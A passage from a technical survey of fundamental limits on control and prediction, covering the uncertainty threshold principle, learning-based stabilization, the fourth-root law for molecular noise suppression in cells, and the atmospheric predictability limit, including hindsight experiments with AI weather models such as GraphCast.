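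a² < 1 + b²/s².

For a = 2, the standard deviation s has to be below 58% of the mean effect b.

The best action is weaker than the one that would cancel the deviation on average. For a = 2 and s = 0.5b, it is 20% weaker, and the mean square deviation settles at 5σ². With these values, trying to cancel the whole deviation at every step would fail, because the variation in the action's effect would leave the mean square deviation as large as before, and the disturbances would keep adding to it.

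The threshold is stricter when a controller acts less often. If deviations double every 5 days, a controller that acts every 5 days can tolerate an s of up to 58% of b. If it acts every 10 days, a is 4 and the limit falls to 26%. These figures apply only loosely to an epidemic, because measures change the growth rate instead of directly adding or removing infections.

A related threshold applies if the effect of each action is certain but the growth factor varies at random. Kostina and colleagues note that the standard deviation of the growth factor must then be below 1, but its mean can be any size because the controller can cancel the average growth.

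Planners who give less weight to future costs may not notice that they have crossed the threshold. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, studied this problem because economists were using models with random parameters to plan policy. When a = 2 and s = 0.6b, the mean square deviation grows by at least 6% per step. If the planner gives each step 10% less weight than the one before, the total cost is still finite and an optimal policy exists, but deviations keep growing on average under that policy. Ku and colleagues therefore recommend checking stability separately.

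### Control capacity

Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, express the threshold in bits. The control capacity of an actuator is the fastest rate at which its actions can shrink a deviation that would otherwise stay constant. For the mean square, it is

½·log₂(1 + b²/s²) bits per step,

and the controller needs more than log₂(a). This is the 1977 condition in another form. Ranade and Sahai prove that nonlinear controllers and controllers with memory have the same capacity as simple linear ones. The data-rate theorem also requires log₂(a) bits, but a sender can protect messages with a good code, whereas no code can make a physical actuator more reliable.

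The definition also covers goals that are stricter or more lenient than a bounded mean square. Suppose each action's effect is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 150% of what was intended.

- To guarantee that the deviation never exceeds some fixed limit, a must be below 2.
- To keep its mean square bounded, a must be below 3.6.
- If a is above about 6, the deviation eventually exceeds any given limit with a probability that approaches 1, whatever the controller does.

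Advance information about the next action's effect increases the capacity. In this example, a controller that knew only whether the next action would be stronger or weaker than average could keep the mean square bounded up to a = 6.4 instead of 3.6.

### What a controller can learn

The controller can learn the average effect of its actions and how much the effects vary from past observations. If each effect is random and independent of the others, the controller cannot predict the next one any more precisely than that, so learning does not raise the uncertainty threshold.

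An effect that is unknown but constant is a much smaller problem, because one action and its result are enough to calculate it if there is no disturbance. The wide intervals for lockdowns probably include some uncertainty of this kind, since a country can observe what its own lockdown does. But it sees the result only after the reporting delay, and if the measure is too weak, infections grow in the meantime.

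Noise can prevent a controller from learning even a constant effect in time to keep a system stable. In *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo considers a system whose next state is the sum of the controller's action, random noise, and a term that equals θ·x^b when the current state x is large. The controller knows the exponent b but not the constant θ. If b is below 4, the controller can estimate θ from past data by least squares and keep the system stable. If b is 4 or more, every controller has some chance of losing control, and the state then grows faster than exponentially. The estimate of θ keeps improving, but the system amplifies the remaining error faster than new data can reduce it.

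### When the system's response is unknown

In 2000, Xie and Guo found how much a controller can handle if it does not even know the form of the system's response. They studied systems of the form

next state = f(x) + u + disturbance,

where f is an unknown function and the disturbances are bounded. The sensor is exact, and actions work immediately and can be of any size. If the controller knew f, it could simply choose u = −f(x), so the only difficulty is what it does not know. It has a guarantee that f is not too steep, meaning that for any two states x and y,

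|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| + c

for some slope L and constant c.

As Guo states the theorem, one controller can keep every such system bounded if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. If L is at or above this value, then for any controller, some function f makes the state unbounded.

Their controller looks up the most similar state it has visited before and assumes that the system will respond as it did then. It chooses its action so that, if this is right, the next state will be in the middle of the range visited so far. Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, gives an example that shows where the number 2.91 comes from. The state starts at 0 and each new state is larger than all earlier ones, so the most similar record is always the previous state. The controller aims at x(t)/2 but misses by L times the distance between the last two states:

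x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + L·(x(t) − x(t−1)).

For L = 2 and a first step of 1, the states are 1, 2.5, 4.25, 5.63 and 5.56. The last state lies within the range already visited, where the controller has nearby records to use. For L = 3, the states keep growing: 1, 3.5, 9.25, 21.9 and 48.8. Trying solutions of the form z^t gives the equation z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0. The rise must end if this equation has no real solution, which happens when (L + ½)² < 4L. This condition holds for slopes L just below 3/2 + √2, but not at or above that value.

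Yao proves that the controller needs to store no more than six well-chosen records for every slope below the limit, whereas an earlier method could need any number of them. In a simulated power converter, the six-record controller had a peak voltage error comparable to that of two standard controllers.

Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that there is a sharp limit on the L a controller can handle for any number of state dimensions, and that this limit falls towards 1 as the number grows. It is below 1.141 for 100 dimensions and below 1.02 for 1,000. In many dimensions, a new state can be far from every earlier one, and earlier records then give little information about it. If L is below 1, differences between states eventually shrink to a bounded size without any control. In high dimensions,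 a controller that initially knows nothing else about f can therefore handle little more than systems that would stay bounded anyway.

These limits are for the worst function that satisfies the slope condition, and an agent usually knows more about f than that condition. For example, if it knows that f is a straight line through the origin, it can learn to control the system however steep the line is. Prior knowledge of the system's form can therefore matter more than the ability to learn quickly.

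### How much data a linear system requires

For linear systems, the remaining question is how long learning takes, because an unstable system keeps moving away while the controller collects data. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2025) describes an earlier result by Chen and Hazan that a controller needs at least n observations to learn a system with n state variables from a single run, and that the state can grow exponentially in the meantime. With 100 state variables and a growth factor of 1.1 per step, it could grow almost 14,000-fold.

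Zhang and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by learning only the unstable part of the system. They apply random inputs and measure the system's response to each one after a number of steps. By then, the effects on the stable modes have mostly died away, leaving those on the unstable modes. They fit a small model to these responses and design a controller for it, treating the stable modes as model error. The amount of data required depends on the number of unstable modes, not the size of the system. A system with 100 state variables and 3 unstable modes needs about as much data as a much smaller system with 3 unstable modes. The stable modes must not respond too strongly to the controller's actions, or they could make the combined system unstable.

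*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) gives a similar result for a method that improves its controller by trial and error. For a system with 100 state variables, 3 unstable modes and one input, the method needs, by the paper's formulas, on the order of 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

An epidemic in Casella's model has only one unstable mode, so a controller has little to learn. But Zhang and colleagues' method uses several runs that each start from rest. A government can't stop and restart an outbreak as an engineer can a machine, so it has to learn while trying to control the outbreak.

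## Keeping molecule numbers steady in a living cell

Cells make and break down their molecules in chemical reactions that happen at random times, so the number of copies of a protein fluctuates. A cell can reduce the fluctuations through feedback, but it senses the number through further random signalling reactions, which give an inaccurate measure when there are few of them. Halving the fluctuations takes about 16 times as many signalling reactions, whereas ordinary averaging would take only four times as many.

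### Random births and deaths

Suppose that a cell makes a protein at an average rate of λ molecules per hour, and that each molecule lasts τ hours on average. The cell then contains N = λτ molecules on average. Each birth or death of a molecule changes the number by one, and together they add 2λ to the variance V per hour. Any surplus also shrinks by itself, because more molecules means more deaths. The variance follows

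dV/dt = 2λ − 2V/τ,

and settles at V = λτ = N.

So the variance equals the mean, as in a Poisson distribution, and the standard deviation is √N. With 10,000 molecules, the standard deviation is 1% of the mean. With 100 it is 10%, and with 10 it is 32%. Hinczewski and Thirumalai (2016), in *Noise control in gene regulatory networks with negative feedback*, note that a cell often has about 10 copies of an mRNA, the working copy of a gene from which the cell makes a protein.

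Unlike a stick or an epidemic, this system is stable without control, because deviations die away at rate 1/τ. The question is how far feedback can narrow the spread below √N. Biologists measure this with the Fano factor, F = V/N, which is 1 without control. If F is 0.25, feedback has halved the standard deviation.

### One noisy signal and any network behind it

Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010), in *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, derived a lower limit on F. Their model specifies three reactions:

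- The control network sets the rate u at which the cell makes the controlled molecule, X₁.
- Each X₁ molecule breaks down after an average lifetime τ.
- The cell makes a signalling molecule, X₂, at a rate of α·x₁, where x₁ is the current number of X₁ molecules.

X₁ might be an mRNA, for example, and X₂ the protein that the cell makes from it. The network between X₂ and u may include any number of other molecules and reactions of any form. Lestas and colleagues replace this network with a hypothetical "control demon" that has a complete record of X₂ and always chooses the best u. No real network can make better use of the same record, so a limit on the demon applies to every network. Bounds for arbitrary controllers on a data link rest on similar reasoning.

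Even the demon cannot work out x₁ exactly, because the number of X₂ births in an hour varies by chance. Lestas and colleagues compare its task to measuring a weak light by counting photons while the light brightens and dims. Old counts are of little use for estimating the present brightness.

### The fourth-root law

Let r = ατ, the average number of X₂ molecules that one X₁ molecule gives rise to in its lifetime. The limit follows from comparing the information the network needs with the information X₂ can carry.

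- Random births and deaths keep making old information about x₁ out of date. To hold the variance at F times its uncontrolled value, the network needs new information at a rate of at least (1/F − 1)/τ, in units of 1.44 bits.
- X₂ carries information only because its production rate varies with x₁. When the network holds x₁ steadier, this rate varies less, so X₂ carries less information. In the same units, its information rate is at most αF.
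- The second rate must be at least as large as the first, so r must be at least (1 − F)/F².

Solving for F gives

F ≥ 2/(1 + √(1 + 4r)).

For large r, the smallest F is about 1/√r. The standard deviation is proportional to the square root of F, so the smallest standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of r.

| X₂ molecules made per X₁ molecule | Smallest F | Smallest standard deviation, compared with no control |
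|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.095 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 10% |

Halving the standard deviation takes at least 12 signalling molecules for each controlled molecule. Halving it again takes at least 240, and a third halving about 4,000. Each further halving multiplies the number by about 16. The derivation treats x₁ as continuous, which is an approximation when there are few molecules, but it treats signalling events as discrete.

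### Why averaging helps so little

Someone measuring the brightness of a steady light can reduce the error by counting photons for longer. After n photons, the relative error is about 1/√n, so counting four times as many halves it. *How biochemical resources determine fundamental limits in cellular sensing* (2013) gives a similar limit for a cell that senses the concentration of a substance. The squared relative error is at least 4 divided by the number of molecules that record the state of the cell's receptors. Keeping the error to 10% requires at least 400 such molecules, and keeping it to 5% requires at least 1,600.

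Inside the cell, births and deaths of X₁ change x₁ while the network is counting births of X₂. If the network averages those counts over a time T, the counting error in its estimate of x₁ has a variance of N/(αT), which falls as T gets longer. But the change in x₁ over the same time has a variance of about 2NT/τ. The best T is roughly where the two variances are equal, at T = √(τ/(2α)).

If the cell makes X₂ at 16 times the rate, the best averaging time becomes a quarter as long. The network then averages over only four times as many events, which halves its error.

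### Bursts and chains of signals

Real signalling usually takes more molecules than the formula suggests. Cells often make molecules in bursts, and a burst of signalling molecules carries only as much information as a single event. Bursts of X₁ also add fluctuations for the network to suppress.

Signals often pass through a chain of molecules, each of which controls how fast the cell makes the next, and every step loses information. Lestas and colleagues calculate that a chain of five steps needs at least 25 times as many births in total as a single step to control x₁ equally well. Sending the signal along several parallel paths does not lower the limit, because the limit depends only on the total number of signalling events.

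A network must also respond correctly to the information it has. *Stochastic fluctuations can reveal the feedback signs of gene regulatory networks* derives a separate bound for a standard model of a gene that represses itself. Feedback can reduce the squared relative spread by at most a factor of 1 + k, where k depends on how steeply the protein represses the gene. Because k is around 1 for a wide range of realistic parameter values, feedback can do little more than halve the squared relative spread.

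### What measurements show

Plasmids are small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. If each copy goes to either daughter cell at random when a bacterium divides, a cell with 20 copies has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of leaving one daughter with none. If the number has drifted down to 5, the chance is 1 in 16. A plasmid that keeps its numbers steady is therefore much less likely to be lost.

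Many plasmids carry genes for molecules that inhibit their own copying. According to Lestas and colleagues, in most plasmids these genes are transcribed tens of thousands of times per cell cycle, from several gene copies with some of the strongest promoters known (a promoter is the stretch of DNA where transcription starts). Some plasmids use small RNAs as inhibitors, which avoids the extra step of making a protein. We would expect all this if precision takes as much signalling as the fourth-root law implies. But the evidence is indirect, because a test of the law would have to compare the measured spread in plasmid numbers with the signalling rate.

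The amounts of many proteins vary a lot between cells. *Origin and Consequences of the Relationship between Protein Mean and Variance* reports no genes whose protein variance was significantly below the value expected from the protein's mean. The paper suggests that physical limits may make a lower variance too demanding for the cell, or that cells may tolerate the fluctuations and have no need to reduce them. The measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

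To find out whether a real circuit could come close to the limit, Hinczewski and Thirumalai modelled an artificial circuit in yeast in which a protein called TetR represses its own gene. Experimenters can weaken the repression by adding a drug. They predict that if each mRNA yields 10 protein units in its lifetime, the best drug concentration reduces F for the mRNA to 0.46, compared with 0.27 for the demon. At any signalling speed, the standard deviation in the best case is at most about 41% above the demon's. Part of the gap exists because the circuit responds to the number of TetR molecules present, which depends on their random loss as well as their production. The parameters came largely from experiments, but the noise reduction is a prediction.

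### How a cell can do better

The fourth-root law assumes that information about X₁ reaches the network only through X₂. If X₁ acted directly on its own production, no signalling step would lose information, and the law would not apply. But when a protein represses its own gene, the effect still passes through gene activation, transcription and translation, each of which happens at random times.

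The law also assumes that the signalling rate is proportional to x₁. A cell could instead amplify small deviations, so that a slight surplus of X₁ raised the signalling rate from almost zero to its maximum. The signal would then stay informative even when x₁ was nearly steady, and the limit on the standard deviation would fall with the square root of the signalling rate. Lestas and colleagues doubt that cells gain much from this. Typical gene regulation responds so gradually that the limit still falls only with the fourth root, and sharper amplification needs extra reactions that themselves lose information.

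Reactions that change two kinds of molecule at once offer another way around the law. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Coupled Reaction Networks for Noise Suppression*, analysed a circuit in which n molecules of X₂ combine into one of X₁, and X₁ slows the production of X₂. Forming each X₁ molecule removes exactly n molecules of X₂, so the number of X₂ molecules reflects the event without counting error. In the best case, F is (n + 1)/(4n). For n = 2, this is 0.375, while the 2010 formula gives a minimum of 0.5 for the same signalling rate.

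The advantage disappears as n increases, because F never falls below 0.25 in this circuit, whereas the fourth-root law permits arbitrarily low values if signalling is fast enough. For circuits with two kinds of molecule and one such combined reaction, Xiao and colleagues found that combining reactions can at most halve the lowest variance that feedback alone achieves. Their analysis assumes small deviations, but simulations of the example agreed with it.

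Even without feedback, a cell can reduce the spread below the baseline of F = 1 by making births more regular. Births and deaths each contribute half of the Poisson variance, so perfectly regular births would reduce F to about 0.5. Production that passes through several steps is partly regular, because two births cannot follow each other immediately. Weidemann, Holehouse and colleagues (2023) measured mRNA variances significantly below the mean for several cell division genes in fission yeast (*The minimal intrinsic stochasticity of constitutively expressed eukaryotic genes is sub-Poissonian*). A model with several steps of production and breakdown explains their results.

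If a cell doesn't need a particular number of molecules, it can reduce their relative spread by making more. With 100 times as many X₁ and X₂ molecules, F stays the same but the mean is 100 times larger, so the relative spread falls tenfold. To get the same reduction with the original number of X₁ molecules, the cell would eventually need 10,000 times as many signalling events. A plasmid cannot increase its numbers as freely, because the bacterium has to support every extra copy.

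Controlling how fast molecules break down, as well as how fast the cell makes them, may not help. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (Nakahira, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the information bound to this case and proves that the added control brings no improvement when the signal passes through a channel with Gaussian noise. The question is open for other channels.

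### Noise elsewhere and weaker responses

Making one molecule steadier has consequences for others. Ripsman, Kell and Hilfinger (2025), in *Using stationary information flows to prove kinetic uncertainty relations*, considered networks of any size in which each molecule can affect the production of all the others but not its own. They proved that the Fano factors and lifetimes of all the molecules satisfy

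(F₁ − 1)/τ₁ + (F₂ − 1)/τ₂ + … ≥ 0.

If one molecule has an F below 1, at least one other must have an F above 1. Suppose a network of two molecules reduces F₁ to 0.25. If both molecules have the same lifetime, F₂ must be at least 1.75. If the second lasts only a tenth as long as the first, the minimum falls to 1.075. Ripsman and colleagues expect the true minimum to be higher for finite lifetimes, and simulations of small networks support this.

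A strongly fluctuating molecule may therefore help keep another one steady, so biologists cannot infer from its fluctuations that the cell controls its molecules badly. The proof does not cover reactions that change two kinds of molecule at once, such as those in Xiao and colleagues' circuit.

Feedback can also weaken or slow a cell's response to signals that it should follow. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, compared a molecule's variance, its sensitivity to an outside signal and its response time with their values without feedback. Calling the three ratios v, s and t, they found that

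v·t/s² > 1/2.

Feedback can therefore at most halve the variance if sensitivity and speed stay the same. Reducing the variance to a quarter requires a response that is at least twice as slow or about 29% less sensitive. Kong and Liu derived the formula for small deviations in networks with two components, and numerical tests with ten components agreed with it. The limit applies even if the feedback molecules add no noise, so making more signalling molecules cannot remove it.

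The effect of feedback also depends on its type. Modi, Dey and Singh (2021), in *Noise suppression in stochastic genetic circuits using PID controllers*, found that proportional feedback reduces fluctuations in protein numbers but also reduces sensitivity. Integral feedback, which responds to the accumulated past error, had no effect on fluctuations caused by random protein production.

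## Forecasting the weather

A weather forecaster cannot correct the atmosphere as a cell corrects its protein numbers, and must rely on prediction alone. Forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are useful for about ten days. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements cannot extend this horizon indefinitely, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large ones. Later studies put the limit at about two weeks. Work with AI weather models has reopened the question of where the limit lies. One model has reproduced the real weather for about a month, but only from starting states that researchers found by using that month's weather.

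### How forecasters make and score a forecast

Every forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's present state that combines observations with an earlier forecast. A physical model then divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of fluid motion and heat to calculate how the air in each cell changes. It represents processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds, only through approximate formulas.

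Meteorologists usually score a forecast of large-scale weather by the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Maps of this height show the troughs and ridges that steer storms. Meteorologists subtract the seasonal average from both the forecast map and the observed map, then calculate the correlation between the two. This anomaly correlation is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for a random day from the same season. By convention, a forecast has skill if the correlation is above 0.6. This is a lenient standard, since a correlation of 0.6 means the forecast accounts for only 36% of the variation in the real pattern.

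By this measure, the best physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), had skill for about 7 days in the late 1980s and about 10 days thirty years later, according to Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*

### Why smaller eddies shorten the horizon

In a chaotic system with a single growth rate, every tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast horizon by the same amount. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that the atmosphere behaves differently because it contains eddies of many sizes, from storms thousands of kilometres across down to small gusts. An error in the small eddies soon spoils the prediction of eddies twice as large, and the error then spreads to the next size up.

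Each of these steps takes about one turnover time, which is the eddy's size divided by the speed of the air in it. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz emphasised, the speed is proportional to the cube root of the size, so the turnover time is proportional to size^(2/3). An eddy half as large therefore takes 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, times as long to turn over.

Suppose that an error takes a time T to reach the largest eddies from those half their size. The step before that took 0.63T, and the one before that 0.63²T. Even an error that starts in infinitely small eddies therefore reaches the largest ones after

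T·(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T.

The table below assumes that T is 5 days and that the largest eddies are 4,000 km across. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Largest eddies that the analysis gets wrong | Time until the error reaches the largest eddies |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 10.1 days |
| 62 km | 12.7 days |
| 8 km | 13.3 days |
| 1 km | 13.5 days |

Correcting all eddies down to 62 km instead of 500 km extends the forecast by 2.5 days. Going from 8 km to 1 km also requires observations eight times as fine, but extends the forecast by less than four hours. No network of instruments, however dense, can extend the forecast to 14 days.

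Lorenz concluded that such a flow can follow deterministic laws and still be "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. Small differences all grow at the same average rate in ordinary chaos, but in the real butterfly effect smaller differences grow faster, so each further reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by less. Lorenz's well-known three-equation model is chaotic but does not have the real butterfly effect, because it lacks a range of eddy sizes.

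### When the horizon is finite

Whether the sum is finite depends on how much energy the small eddies have. The energy spectrum E(k) describes this, where the wavenumber k is larger for smaller eddies. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) explains that the time for each step must be proportional to 1/√(k³·E), because no other combination of k and E has the units of time. If E is proportional to k^(−5/3), the time is proportional to k^(−2/3), which is the size^(2/3) rule above. In a steeper spectrum, small eddies have less energy and turn over more slowly.

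| Energy spectrum | Turnover time of an eddy half as large | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) | 63% | 2.7T |
| k^(−7/3) | 79% | 4.8T |
| k^(−3) | 100% | no limit |

Lorenz did the calculation for the two shallower spectra and expected the limit to disappear at k^(−3). Leung and colleagues repeated the calculation with more accurate integrals. They found that at k^(−3) the time for an eddy to lose its predictability was proportional to size^0.05, so smaller eddies still lost theirs slightly faster than larger ones. A direct simulation of the flow gave an exponent of 0.24. The limit is therefore finite at k^(−3), and only a steeper spectrum removes it. But with an exponent of 0.05, the sum is about 29T, so the limit would hardly matter in practice.

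According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's calculation is that he used the k^(−5/3) spectrum for large weather systems, where k^(−3) fits theory and observations better. Sun and Zhang (2020), in *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability*, also take k^(−3) as the observed spectrum at the scale of weather systems. Below a few hundred kilometres, the spectrum is closer to k^(−5/3).

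We can combine the two. Suppose the change occurs at 500 km. The three steps from 500 to 4,000 km then take a time T each, and all the steps between smaller eddies add only 1.7T, for a total of 4.7T. The horizon is still finite, but a forecaster who knew every eddy larger than 500 km, and nothing about smaller ones, could predict the weather for 3T, almost two-thirds of that time.

The forecast horizon of the real atmosphere may not be finite in the strict mathematical sense, but this makes no difference to a forecaster. In an apparent contradiction of Lorenz, mathematicians have proved that for a two-dimensional fluid with viscosity, the error at any chosen time is at most a fixed multiple of the initial error, so a small enough initial error would allow a forecast for any date. Leung and colleagues show that for spectra shallower than k^(−3), this multiple keeps increasing as a simulation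 includes smaller eddies, until it includes those that viscosity smooths out, which in air are about a millimetre across. By the size^(2/3) rule, a millimetre eddy in the example above turns over in about a fifth of a second. Once the errors are smaller than that eddy, making them ten times smaller extends the forecast by less than a second.

The butterfly effect may not be what limits forecasts now. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states, for two winter storms. The initial differences were strongest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that errors in large eddies may often spoil a forecast before errors in the smallest ones have spread to larger scales. In that case, better observations of the large eddies would still help considerably. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in a two-dimensional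 fluid without viscosity, the interaction of many eddies can even make the large-scale motion more predictable. Air moves in three dimensions at small scales, so this result may not apply to the scales that matter most for Lorenz's argument.

### The two-week estimate

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees the eventual loss of predictability but does not give its rate. Estimates of the rate come from models. In 1966, Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early global model doubled every five days, and extrapolated a limit of about two weeks. In 1969, Lorenz's turbulence model gave a limit of slightly more than two weeks.

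Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more detailed models. They ran ECMWF's model on a grid of about 9 km, starting from six dates in December 2015 and June 2016. For each date they made ten 20-day forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the analysis, and ten more with differences a tenth as large. They left the model unchanged, so all differences between the forecasts came from the starting states.

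With the smaller differences, the forecasts were useful for up to five days longer, or about 15 days in total. Small-scale weather such as thunderstorms gained much less. At 15 days, forecasts could still be badly wrong. Northern Europe was unusually cold in early January 2016, but the standard forecast made 15 days earlier missed this. One of the runs with a tenth of the usual error predicted slightly above-normal temperatures there and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were in fact normal to slightly warm. At that range, each of these runs was barely more informative than a random day from the same season.

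In a summary by Penn State, his university, Zhang put the limit at "about two weeks" on average. The experiment supports this as a practical ceiling, since Zhang and colleagues think that reducing errors to a tenth of today's is probably out of reach. It is weaker evidence for a finite horizon in Lorenz's sense. If errors grew at a single rate, a gain of five days from a tenfold improvement would mean that they double every 1.5 days, and the next tenfold improvement would add another five days. Lorenz's argument implies that it would add less. The experiment cannot show which is right because it tested only one reduction in the initial error.

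The estimate also depends on the model. Two runs of the same model drift apart at a rate that depends on the model, and this matches the atmosphere's rate only if the model represents small-scale processes correctly. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a second model on a 3 km grid, but could run only one pair of simulations. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method and the experiments. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) describes the extra five days as the best case, assuming a nearly perfect model. Other simulations gave somewhat longer limits, with errors levelling off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

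### AI weather models

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds the result back in. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, moves forward in steps of 6 hours. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, consists of four networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Developers train such networks on about 40 years of past weather, mostly from the ERA5 reanalysis. To produce ERA5, ECMWF used one physical model to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere for every hour since the mid-20th century.

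Many researchers, including Lorenz, doubted that past weather could be used to forecast future weather. They were thinking of a method that finds a past day almost identical to today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Close matches almost never occur because it takes so many variables to describe the atmosphere, and by one estimate the method would need 10^30 years of records. Neural networks need far less data because they fit a smooth rule to all of it, and what they learn from a storm in one region helps them predict similar storms elsewhere.

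The best AI models now match or beat physical models on many standard scores for forecasts of up to two weeks, and they use a small fraction of the computing power. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have recently begun to rival physical models in probabilistic forecasts about a month ahead. In a test with ERA5 data, the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather kept its anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.3 days, close to the 10 days of ECMWF's physical model. AI has therefore made forecasts somewhat more accurate with much less computing power, but a single forecast still can't predict a particular day's weather much further ahead than physical models could.

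Beucler and colleagues also point out some weaknesses. AI models depend on physical models for their training data and usually for their starting states, and they can do worse on record-breaking extremes, which are absent from the training data. Many also produce forecasts that are too smooth, because training usually minimises squared error. If a storm could hit either of two cities, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is a weak storm over both. Such a forecast improves the average score but hides the danger from anyone who has to prepare.

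### A month of skill in hindsight

An AI model's output changes smoothly with its input, so a computer can calculate how changing each number in the starting state would affect the forecast. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used this calculation to search for the starting states that would give the best GraphCast forecasts.

- They ran GraphCast from an ERA5 state and compared the forecast with what happened afterwards according to ERA5.
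- They calculated how the error depended on each number in the starting state, and shifted all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduced it.
- They repeated this up to 100 times for the first two days of the forecast, then lengthened the forecast by three days and continued, until it covered 14 or 32 days.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. On average, the squared error at ten days fell by 86%, and it fell by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these cases they used the full 32 days, and the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant until day 33. The changes to the starting states were on average about as large as the usual errors in an analysis.

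Vonich and Hakim concluded that the atmosphere is probably predictable at large scales for at least a month. If small eddies always spoiled a forecast within two weeks, they argued, no starting state should give a skilful forecast of the real weather for a month. Small eddies may therefore affect large ones less than Lorenz thought. GraphCast's grid, with a spacing of about 110 km, is too coarse to represent small eddies, so the result applies only to large weather systems.

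The search used the weather it was supposed to predict. A simple chaotic rule shows why this is a problem. The rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, and at every step doubles it and drops the whole part. In binary, this moves the digits one place to the left, so the first digit after each step is the next digit of the starting number. Suppose an instrument measures the first ten digits, and we then toss a coin 20 times and write the results as digits 11 to 30. The new starting number agrees with the measurement to within one part in 1,000, and the rule reproduces all 20 tosses exactly, even though nobody could have predicted them.

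A good starting state found afterwards is therefore not a forecast. In a chaotic model, small changes to the start have large effects later, so someone who knows the outcome can often adjust the start until the model produces it. Such a state shows that the model can follow the real weather closely, but not that anyone could have known beforehand which of the many states consistent with the observations would make it do so.

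The precision these forecasts require supports the same conclusion. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days in most cases because longer forecasts needed finer adjustments than 32-bit numbers allow, and they switched to 64-bit numbers for the rest. In GraphCast, small differences double about once a day. A difference that kept doubling for 32 days would grow about 4 billion-fold, but 32-bit numbers are precise only to about one part in 17 million, which is still far more precise than any measurement of wind or temperature.

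Vonich and Hakim tested whether their corrections were specific to GraphCast by giving Pangu-Weather the same corrected starting states. Pangu-Weather's squared error fell by at most 21%, on day 4, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. If the corrections had only brought the starting states closer to the truth, both models should have improved by similar amounts. Pangu-Weather could use only part of each corrected state, which explains some of the difference, but much of the correction evidently offset GraphCast's own faults.

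The corrections may also partly fix a real error in ERA5. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. Forecasters could correct such an error without knowing the future. But adding the average correction to every starting state reduced GraphCast's error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the benefit came from changes specific to each date, and finding those required knowing the later weather.

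### Correcting the model instead of the start

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim kept the starting state fixed and changed the model. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they added a small correction to the weights of GraphCast's network, the numbers set during training. They again chose the correction in hindsight, so that the forecast matched the next ten days of weather.

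| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's squared error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model, with a new correction for each day | 87% |

Both kinds of correction work about equally well, so the improvement does not show where the original error came from. The 2020 results could mean that ERA5's starting states were wrong, GraphCast was wrong, or both were.

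The experiments also weaken an argument against overfitting as an explanation, where overfitting means matching the particular data used in a search without capturing anything that holds more generally. The argument is that a starting state may seem too small to store so much of the future, since it contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it reproduced. But when Vonich and Hakim corrected just one of the network's weight matrices, using only 1,536 adjustable numbers, the error on day 10 still fell by 71%. Evidently, someone who knows the outcome can remove most of a ten-day error with very few adjustments.

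They then tried to use Pangu-Weather to separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast. The search kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise changed only GraphCast. With this rule, the corrected starting states reduced GraphCast's typical error by 31%, compared with 79% without it. In Pangu-Weather, the reduction rose from 14% to 21%. Correcting both GraphCast and the starting state still reduced GraphCast's error by 75%, so most of the improvement had shifted from the starting state to the model.

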